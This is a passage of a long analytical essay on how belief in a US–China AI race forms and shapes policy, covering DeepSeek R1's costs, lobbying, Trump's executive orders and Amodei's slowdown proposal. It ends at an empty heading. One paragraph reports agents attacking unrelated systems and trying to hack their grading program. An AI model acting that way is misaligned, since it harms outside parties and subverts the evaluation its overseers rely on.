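The famous cases give a misleading idea of how often leaders overestimate their rivals. People remember the missile gap because it was embarrassing and helped to decide an election. They are less likely to remember a forecast that was about right, or an alarm that a few officials looked into and dropped. A collection of "mistaken sprints" can't show how common such mistakes are either, because its examples were chosen for being mistakes.

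American analysts underestimated the Soviet Union again soon after the missile gap. When the United States had 800 Minuteman missiles, The New Republic's *The Secretary Defense* commented that the Russians "seem to have dropped right out of the arms race". In 1965, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 514 to 582 ICBM launchers in fiscal year 1968. McNamara raised this to between 600 and 700 in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, but the actual number was higher still. Distrusting every warning about Soviet missiles because of the missile gap would have been a mistake within a few years.

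These cases are also nearly all American, and they provide much more evidence about speed and spending than about safety. Fear of a rival helped to start the Manhattan Project and made it easier to fund missiles and computers. There is less evidence that it led anyone to skip precautions. The clearest example is probably the Vanguard explosion, which destroyed one rocket and hurt nobody.

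## How the belief forms and spreads in the AI debate

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within days American politicians were comparing it to Sputnik. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", according to *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026). The comparison may fit better than Schumer intended, because Sputnik and R1 were both real achievements from which Americans drew some wrong conclusions.

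### What DeepSeek built

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made it from an earlier model, V3. The company first trained V3's base version on thousands of examples of clear, step-by-step thinking. It then used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error that rewards good answers. Next it trained the model on the better answers the model had produced, along with ordinary writing. A second round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less likely to cause harm. R1-Zero, an earlier version trained without the examples, reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

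R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, four months before R1. Arbel and Tokson point out that o1 also made DeepSeek's job easier, because although OpenAI kept its methods secret, the release proved that training models to reason worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. While R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could follow quickly, it was therefore only weak evidence that one could make such an advance first.

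### What it cost

People seem to have been most impressed by the claim that DeepSeek had matched the best American AI for less than $6 million. That figure comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which is about the base model and came out the month before R1. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million hours of chip time used to train V3 by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The company acknowledged that this left out its earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries, since it counts only chip time.

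DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 itself until September 2025, when it gave a figure of $294,000 in the journal Nature. As Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains, this was in addition to the cost of the base model. Together, the published costs are:

| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| V3: main training run | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training to handle longer texts | $238,000 |
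| V3: final tuning | $10,000 |
| R1: turning the base model into a reasoning model | $294,000 |
| Earlier research and experiments, salaries | Not included |

Some of the coverage in September was more misleading than the coverage in January. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* reported that training had cost $294,000 "all told", then mentioned the other $6 million a paragraph later. It also treated the figure as refuting a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model might one day cost $100 billion. Amodei was talking about much larger future models, so the cost of one stage of R1's training could not refute his prediction. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reported that DeepSeek trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to about $82,000, so the $294,000 probably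 covers other work.

DeepSeek's low cost appears to have been real. Scientific American reports that rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions of dollars, which is far more than V3 and R1 together. DeepSeek's account of the V3 training run is also believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, but it saves a lot of computing by using only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) put V3's size and the amount of its training data into standard formulas, which predicted about 2.5 million hours of chip time, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek had reported. So the company had trained its model efficiently, but the usual relationship between computing power and results still held.

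Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could not talk about them because of American export controls. The check on V3's training cannot rule this out, because DeepSeek may own chips that it did not use for that run. DeepSeek admitted in its September paper that it owned some A100s, an older restricted chip, and had used them for early experiments. It could have bought those before the controls began.

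### How markets and politicians read it

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek's R1 had been out for a week, and the cost of its V3 model had been public for about a month. The delay suggests that investors were reacting to the news coverage and to each other at least as much as to the evidence. Unlike the politicians, many investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips, which would have been bad for Nvidia whichever country the models came from.

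Liu and Widder studied how four groups wrote about DeepSeek in the months after the release: the US government, Chinese state media, and users of Reddit and of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The groups interpreted the Nvidia H800, the chip DeepSeek had used, in quite different ways. Nvidia had designed the chip with reduced performance to sell in China without breaking export rules. A committee of the US House of Representatives accused Nvidia of "skirting" the controls and asked whether banned chips were also reaching China through Singapore. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that controls could hold China back. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price. On Zhihu, engineers cheered for DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

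The engineers on Zhihu probably understood the situation best. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also acknowledges DeepSeek's skill but predicts that the American advantage in computing power will matter more.

In Washington, almost any explanation of DeepSeek's R1 model became a reason for alarm. If DeepSeek had succeeded with weak chips, China's engineers were formidable, and if it had secretly used strong ones, chips were getting past export controls. Air Force officers had reasoned similarly about Soviet missiles that nobody could find. Officials even argued that R1's low cost was a reason to build data centres faster, though it might have suggested that America needed fewer of them.

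Politicians also used R1 to defend what they had already done. On the day R1 was released, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke it. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so R1 did not cause the decision.

### Press coverage

American news organisations spread the Sputnik comparison widely. *The AI Security Bubble* (2026) connects it with the growing popularity of the phrase "arms race" for competition between the United States and China. Reporters kept using this frame for later news. When DeepSeek published a paper in September that gave R1's training cost, the CTV News article *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* predicted new debate about Beijing's place in the AI race, although the paper was about one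 company's training methods.

Some of the coverage is advertising. In 2017, The Atlantic ran a sponsored article by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, which compared the contest over AI to the space race and suggested it might matter more. According to Transformer, the article was part of the first wave of American warnings, which came after China published a national AI plan that year.

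It is unclear how much the press changed what people believe. The Pew and Public First polls were both from June 2026, nearly a year and a half after R1, and neither could show what its respondents had thought before. News stories could follow public worry as well as cause it.

### Official commissions

Government bodies can make a belief respectable because readers assume somebody has checked it. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and many of its other members came from the technology industry. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials around then were moving from worrying generally about misuse of AI to worrying specifically that China would reach AGI first.

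The most extreme official proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", and Reuters reported the claim in a short article without challenging it.

The commission's annual report gives almost no support for Helberg's claim. It mentions AGI only a handful of times in 793 pages and 344 endnotes, always in the passages that recommend the race. The report documents China's wish to lead in AI generally, which is different from trying to build a machine that outperforms people at everything.

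The report also contains some basic mistakes. It refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that has never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as a "closed model". In a single sentence, it defines AGI both as AI that is at least as good as people and as AI that surpasses the best of them at every task, which leaves unclear which of the two Congress would have been funding.

These errors don't prove that the commission was wrong about China. People who mix up product names can still be right about a rival's intentions, and a secret Chinese project would not have appeared in public documents. Some members may have thought that the United States should build AGI first whatever China was doing. But then their argument for the programme did not depend on China racing, and Helberg should not have presented Chinese racing as a fact. The commission offered less evidence of a Chinese crash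 programme to build AGI than the real test flights and satellite that started the belief in a missile gap.

The idea of a new Manhattan Project was already popular when the commission wrote. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had called for one in an essay a few months earlier. 观察者网's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), a Chinese account of a Guardian report, presents the commission as taking up Aschenbrenner's reasoning. That is plausible, but similar arguments do not show that the commission relied on his essay.

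### Companies and lobbyists

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the fullest account of who promotes the race narrative and traces how the technology industry has used it since 2017. Liu's article for Transformer, which draws heavily on the paper, cites advertisements, essays, industry papers, congressional testimony, political donations and interviews.

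The article divides the history into three periods. From 2017, companies used fear of China to resist regulation and win military contracts. Under President Biden, a group of officials, researchers and donors wanted to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Many of them thought AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance. Since 2025, the Trump administration has used the same rivalry to argue for fewer rules and for selling American technology abroad.

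Over these years, people used the threat from China to argue for very different things:

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Few limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on selling chips to China |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on selling chips to China |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | The defeat of a safety-testing bill in California |
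| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules |

Anthropic and Nvidia make incompatible claims about the best way to stay ahead, and each company's policy would suit its own business. Tighter controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while looser ones would give Nvidia more customers. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that the narrative can support regulation as well as deregulation, because tying AI to national security can encourage the government to review and license American models.

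Lobbyists may be appealing to a belief that politicians already hold more than creating a new one. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This tactic would not work if politicians were indifferent to China. But each time lobbyists use it, they give politicians another reason to think of AI as a race.

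Some evidence suggests that politicians pick up the idea from companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed the themes of a series of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses connected American values with letting companies develop AI freely, and several senators then took this up. Chris Coons, a Democrat, contrasted China's insistence on Communist Party values with AI that would strengthen democracy and open markets. The order is only weak evidence of influence, because witnesses normally speak before most senators ask questions. American senators had also been hearing about China for years. At a hearing in May 2025 titled "Winning the AI Race", they worried that the American lead was eroding fast (UTS, 2025).

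Shared wording can also suggest where an idea came from. According to Fudan University, a White House memorandum accused mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Anthropic uses the same phrase. Arbel and Tokson report that the company blames DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax for more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The government may well have relied on Anthropic, since outsiders can't see the company's accounts. That also makes the accusation difficult for anyone else to check.

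People can bring a belief into government when they change jobs, without any lobbying. Michael Kratsios, the government's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Helberg advised Palantir's chief executive and later joined the State Department. Several officials behind Biden's chip controls had worked at research centres whose staff already saw AI as a contest with China. These moves are not necessarily improper, because a government that wants people who understand AI will find many of them in the industry.

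### OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the government its suggestions for President Trump's AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the document mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. The proposals include building data centres faster, using more AI in government, and letting companies train models on copyrighted work.

OpenAI would have wanted all of these proposals even if China had no AI industry. It needs data centres, it sells to governments, and newspapers and authors were suing it over copyright. This makes it hard to believe China was the main reason for every proposal. But the arguments about China could still be sound. If Chinese companies can train on any book and American companies can't, American models may be worse. A careful official would want to know how much worse, and whether OpenAI could pay the authors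 instead.

OpenAI had used a similar argument before. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. That conclusion is among the better evidence of insincerity because the official heard the claim in person. Still, it is one person's opinion, and Altman may have believed a false rumour.

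OpenAI's rivals also wrote about competition. Abiri quotes Google's description of a "global AI competition" and Anthropic's support for the government's effort to strengthen "America's dominance". Anthropic was echoing the government's stated aim. Any company writing to that administration had a reason to do the same, so some of the influence probably ran from the White House to the companies. Counting how often a document mentions China does not show whether its writers believed what they wrote or thought their readers wanted to hear it.

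### Choosing a measure

Someone who wants to claim that China is ahead can nearly always find a true statistic to support the claim. Tran (2025) recounts how Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, divided AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Huang said that China had twice as much energy as the United States, but that America was "generations ahead" in chips. Companies can quote the energy comparison when they want cheaper electricity, or the chip comparison when they want to sell more chips abroad.

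Other claims only sound precise. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. That might be true of some kinds of government spending, but it can't be true of private investment, where the United States is far ahead. Listeners who don't know which spending Wang meant will probably think China is outspending the United States overall.

A short lead, such as three months, can also be taken to mean either that America is winning or that it has nearly lost. The British International Studies Association (BISA) summarises research on AI narratives in which the United States appears mainly as a leader under challenge. Almost any news about China can be made to fit this picture. People can see a strong Chinese model as proof of the challenge, and a weak one as a sign that the policy of holding China back is working and should continue.

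Liu and Widder trace a cycle in chip export controls much like the one Arbel and Tokson warn about. The controls led Nvidia to make weaker chips for China. DeepSeek did well with those chips, and American officials used its success to argue for more controls. But Liu and Widder go too far when they suggest that commentary on the race does not describe a fact. Their comparison shows that people interpreted the same model differently, but it can't show whether the two countries were competing.

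### Self-interest and sincerity

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. China has made real progress since 2023 on every measure that matters here. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese laboratories kept improving under export controls by making their models and software use chips more efficiently. Someone who warned in 2023 that these laboratories would soon be only a few months behind the leaders would have been right.

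Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes a stronger claim, that there is a race for global dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling this idea largely "a fiction", because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's related conclusion that people linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. China can be close behind in ordinary AI without being in that race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is therefore consistent with benchmark scores that show a small gap, and it doesn't address worries about those scores.

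It has become harder to argue that only Americans talk about a race. In *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, Lin (2026) reported in September that China's leading AI companies wanted to overtake the United States, whatever it took. In the same month, a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote of having "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", in a post that Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu was mainly describing competition between companies and expected AI to take over the work anyway, but also did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

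Many Americans who warn about China also seem sincere. Transformer's article says so, and the private remarks of President Biden's aides suggest it too. The heads of similar companies also talk about China differently, which self-interest alone would not explain. According to 观察者网, Amodei is the most vocal about China, Altman and Zuckerberg treat it more as a matter of business, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind rarely mentions it. Google still wrote about global competition in its submission. Personal conviction seems to affect what these executives say, while their companies' lobbyists use whatever argument works.

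Amodei's company, Anthropic, has spent millions of dollars lobbying for stricter safety rules, which would also apply to its own models. But Amodei also says that the United States can slow down only as much as it can without letting China catch up. A sincere belief that China is close could still have the effect critics fear, because it could limit how much caution even a worried company will accept.

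The critics have interests as well. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The foundation works on catastrophic risks from AI and would presumably welcome a weakening of the race narrative. However, the article discloses this funding and also criticises the case for chip controls, which organisations funded by the same foundation had helped to make. As with OpenAI, a financial interest is not enough to refute Transformer's argument.

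A writer's motives are hard to infer from a text, because a sincere person and a cynical one can write the same sentence. After publishing his essay about a race to superintelligence, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy and chips and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The essay could be seen as good advertising for the fund, but someone who truly expected a huge expansion of AI would also have invested in energy and chips.

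*When the Chips are Down* also focuses on people who promote the narrative. To show that self-interest leads companies to talk about China, researchers would also need to study companies that would benefit just as much but don't mention it, and people who repeat the narrative with nothing to gain. They could compare how often organisations brought up China in their submissions on the AI Action Plan, including universities and charities whose requests had nothing to gain from the rivalry.

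Comparing what someone says before and after their interests change would be even more revealing. In 2016, when Facebook hoped to return to the Chinese market, Zuckerberg went jogging in Tiananmen Square. Two years later, under pressure in the Senate over a privacy scandal, he warned that limits on American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. The shift looks opportunistic, but relations between the two countries had also become much worse in those two years, and he may simply have changed his mind, as many other Americans did.

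## Decisions by Western governments and AI companies

When American leaders hold back an AI safety measure because of China, they usually say that the United States is ahead. In May 2026, for example, President Trump called off an order on testing new AI models, saying he wanted to protect the American lead. This fits poorly with the claim that people speed up because they believe an authoritarian rival leads in technology, since Trump believed the United States was ahead. But fear of losing a lead might have much the same effect as fear of being behind.

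### The order that Trump called off

The order grew out of fears about hacking. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Claude Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Banks were worried about how good AI had become at finding weaknesses in software. Some of Trump's allies then looked for ways to give trusted security experts early access to such models.

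*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order. Most of it told federal agencies to protect their own computer systems. The part that drew attention let companies volunteer their models for government testing up to 90 days before release. A developer could ask whether its model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and the National Security Agency would set the threshold using classified tests. The company could then give the government and "trusted partners" early access to find and fix security flaws before public release. The draft explicitly ruled out any mandatory licence.

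The White House invited company heads to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on Thursday 21 May. Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks all spoke with the president, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. One official said that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly relayed industry concerns that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in flight.

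Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump told reporters he hadn't liked parts of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He said the order "could have been a blocker".

### How much China mattered

Trump held his belief before anyone drafted the order, and it was accurate. That spring, US government testers had put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind the American frontier. The timing suggests that Trump heard an argument about China only hours before he acted. This is unusually direct evidence for the second link in the claim, between belief and decision-maker.

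The evidence that the argument changed Trump's mind is weaker. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". One person in the industry raised objections unrelated to China, asking why the Treasury would have a leading role in fixing security flaws when other agencies had more experience, and whether companies could still share their models with allied governments during the 90 days. Nextgov heard that the delay was because several chief executives couldn't make it to the ceremony. None of these accounts includes what Zuckerberg or Musk told the president, and both run companies that the review might have delayed.

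Trump's stated reason suggests that he would not have signed even if he had learned that China was years behind, because he would still have had a lead to protect. In Armstrong's formal model, a team with a bigger lead can take more precautions, but Trump treated precautions as something that could only damage the lead.

A 90-day review could have shortened the American lead substantially, depending on how the lead is measured. If every American company had used the full 90 days, each model would have reached the public about three months later. The best American models on the market would still have been about five months ahead of DeepSeek's by the testers' estimate. Almost no lead would have remained by Raschka's measure in December, which put the best open Chinese model 93 days behind. But the delay would not have grown with each release, because companies could have trained their next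 model while the government tested the last one. The order also did not restrict what companies did with a model internally.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that the delay had a downside. They also doubt that the government had enough staff to keep up, since companies had recently released six models in three months. Testing itself costs little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the kind of tests outside evaluators run would add about 0.1% to the cost of a large training run. People at AI laboratories suggested 1% instead, to allow for staff, complexity and delay.

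Bessent's position is the best reason to doubt that fear of China makes officials careless. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Few officials have sounded more afraid of a Chinese lead, yet Bessent was reportedly in the White House group that wanted Trump to sign. He had spent April warning banks about hacking, and he may have found that danger easier to picture than most of his colleagues did.

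### The order that Trump signed

On 2 June, twelve days after calling off the ceremony, Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. It wasn't immediately clear how else the two versions differed, according to the Associated Press report that Fortune published as *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

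China had not fallen further behind in those twelve days, and there is no sign that Trump had changed his mind about who was winning, so his belief in an American lead can't explain both decisions. The belief might explain why the review shrank from 90 days to about 30, if officials looked for a length he would accept as harmless to the lead.

Commercial pressure would have shortened the review too. A company that volunteered its model would have released it later than a competitor that didn't, so American companies would have had reason to want a short review even if China had no AI industry. Trump was also under pressure to sign something. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had asked for mandatory testing, which would have gone much further than either order.

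With the two orders, the government first dropped a precaution, then brought it back in a weaker form. If concern about China explains the change, it reduced testing by about two months per model, though the scheme was voluntary.

### "Whoever wins with AI wins"

Trump faced a larger request in September. On the 12th, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk made similar appeals. Trump refused within two days. He told journalists that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

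*While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that he was worried about giving up America's edge over China and thought that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. In May he had weighed a precaution against the lead, but now he was describing the lead as a kind of precaution. Anyone who accepted this argument would have a safety reason to go faster.

Trump also used the China argument against people with other complaints. *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) describes posts in which he argued that China would gain most from a slowdown and attacked opposition to data centres. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community. Most of these opponents were probably thinking about electricity bills or noise. It is hard to believe that a politician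 who gives the same answer to safety researchers and to people who don't want a data centre nearby based it on a careful estimate of Chinese AI.

As in May, Trump later accepted something milder. On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

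Around the same time, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although the White House had just taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He has repeatedly refused to slow the industry but has allowed small, voluntary precautions for companies.

### Slowing the rival down

Worried about its rival China, the Biden administration tried to hold it back in October 2022 by restricting sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Three weeks earlier, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had explained that the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now needed "as large of a lead as possible". As in May 2026, American officials believed they were ahead. They were clearly right about chips, and the policy would have made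 no sense otherwise, since a country can't withhold technology that its rival already makes better.

The belief came before the US controls on chip exports to China. There is also less reason to suspect that officials used it as an excuse, because the controls cost powerful American companies a lot of money. AI was only one reason for the controls, since officials also wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons research and surveillance. The Cairo Review describes the controls as the defensive half of a strategy whose other half was to help American companies pursue AGI.

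A year after the chip controls on China, President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. His aides added this rule for American developers even though they cared a great deal about keeping China from getting to powerful AI first. They may have thought the United States could add the rule without falling behind because the controls were holding China back.

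Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, complained that the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough. He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Less than a week later, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was much better than anything Nvidia could previously sell there legally.

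The H200 decision is hard to reconcile with Trump's other statements. If protecting the lead over China was important enough to stop a voluntary safety review, it should presumably also have stopped the sale of powerful chips to China. Nvidia argues that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American technology if they can buy it, and this may have persuaded Trump. A simpler explanation is that he dislikes restrictions on American business, whether they come from safety officials or from people who want to contain China.

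### SB 1047, Biden's order and the Action Plan

Opponents of California's SB 1047 warned about China, but Governor Gavin Newsom didn't mention China in his veto message of September 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut them down. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also said that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

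Newsom had plenty of local reasons for a veto. The companies employ his constituents and pay taxes in his state, and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had asked him to stop the bill. Lobbyists could have convinced him privately that the bill would help China, but his signing of SB 53 exactly a year after the veto makes this less likely. That law makes the developers of frontier models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. DeepSeek released R1 between the two decisions, so a governor moved by fear of China should have been more reluctant to regulate in 2025 than in 2024. However, SB 53 is a much weaker law, and the companies fought it less.

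The repeal of Biden's AI order in January 2025 removed the duty to report safety tests, which was a precaution, but talk of foreign competition probably didn't cause the repeal. Republicans had promised it in their July 2024 platform, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump cancelled the order on his first day along with others of Biden's, as a new president could have done without any foreign rival. Talk of competition did accompany the repeal, since three days later Trump signed a replacement that made American "global AI dominance" the aim of policy.

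By July 2025, winning the race had become the US administration's official reason for its AI policy. It titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and compared the contest to the space race. The plan has more than 90 recommendations, many of which would help companies build AI faster, for example by speeding up permits for data centres and steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. It describes the United States as the current leader in AI models and computing hardware.

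The Action Plan also recommends precautions, including research on how AI models work and how to control them, government tests of frontier models for national-security risks, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. Officials justified these, too, as ways to win the race, arguing that an army won't rely on a system it can't predict.

It is hard to tell how many of the plan's measures to speed up AI development depended on concern about China. OpenAI and other companies had already asked for some of them, and the administration had promised to cut regulation in many industries where China is not discussed as a threat.

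### Military spending

The Pentagon offers a better example of officials who thought they were behind. In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. She said it would help overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass", meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. Hicks wanted to use American AI, which she thought was better, to make up for China's lead in numbers.

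Pentagon spending on AI and autonomous systems has grown a lot. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in its 2025 budget and $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the second includes aircraft and boats as well as software. Fear of China is one cause of the growth, but the war in Ukraine showed armies what cheap drones can do, and would probably have led to a similar programme without a Chinese threat.

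The Pentagon did not obviously sacrifice safety to speed up Replicator. Seven months before Hicks's announcement, it had updated its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain designs before development and again before use. Its attitude changed later, when Pete Hegseth told the military to worry more about moving slowly than about imperfect alignment. Hegseth faced the same rival as Hicks and had much the same information about it, which suggests that his politics and his view of rules explain the difference.

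### Europe's rival is mostly the United States

European officials say Europe is behind. In a 2024 report on the European Union's economy, requested by the European Commission, Mario Draghi called for closing the "innovation gap with the US and China". He later asked for a pause in the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules by up to 16 months.

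The Commission's official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. Companies would have had to follow rules without knowing what counted as compliance. Competitiveness was the larger theme of the package, and European companies had been lobbying for a delay since the summer. Perhaps the Commission would have been stricter about its deadline if Europe had an AI company comparable to OpenAI.

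This is the closest case to a government relaxing a precaution because it believed it was behind. But most of the companies Europe wants to catch are American, and Draghi's main comparison was with the United States. European officials could want the delay without fearing an authoritarian state, just as Americans in the 1980s were alarmed by Japan, a democracy. The proposal also did not change the duties of companies that build the largest general-purpose models, which would pose most of the catastrophic risk.

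### How far Amodei thinks the lead can stretch

Unlike most company heads, Amodei has said how a belief about China should affect the pace of AI. In an interview early in 2025 with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, he argued that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months of that lead on safety. He said export controls would help create the lead.

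*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) applies the idea to a slowdown and gives two reasons for wanting one. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some at the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He thought a more capable swarm could do enormous damage within six to 12 months.

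Amodei sees China as the limit on how far democracies can slow down, but neither of these reasons is about China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes his essay as arguing that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and give China the means to dominate democracies militarily.

By this rule, how cautious a democracy can be depends on how far behind it thinks China is. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the American government's estimate would allow up to eight months of caution, and DeepSeek's own would allow two. An estimate that China was level would allow none. By his own account, Amodei therefore fits the claim that believing authoritarian states lead in technology speeds up the race, because he would accept less caution if he thought the American lead was smaller.

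Bauschard, a critic of the rule, asks which capabilities the lead is in, and how a small advantage in one model would lead to military domination when a country also needs factories, energy and engineers. He also finds it odd that Amodei worries about AI in general escaping human control, but expects Chinese AI to stay under the Chinese state's control. This criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei does mention that Chinese projects could lose control of their AI. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that China already leads in open-weight models, where Amodei's plan would stop American companies from competing.

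In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) accepts that the lead is a limit but thinks it is far too short to be useful. In his view, making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, so the United States needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research now to show that America is serious, and resume racing, as slowly as possible, only if China refused.

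Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks people measure the lead wrongly. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and this will matter more as AI does more of the research, because extra chips will work like extra researchers. On this view, a country with more chips could slow down for a while, lose little, and then use them to move ahead again. The advantage would be smaller than it looks if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, and Parrack considers both cases.

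### Anthropic's delay

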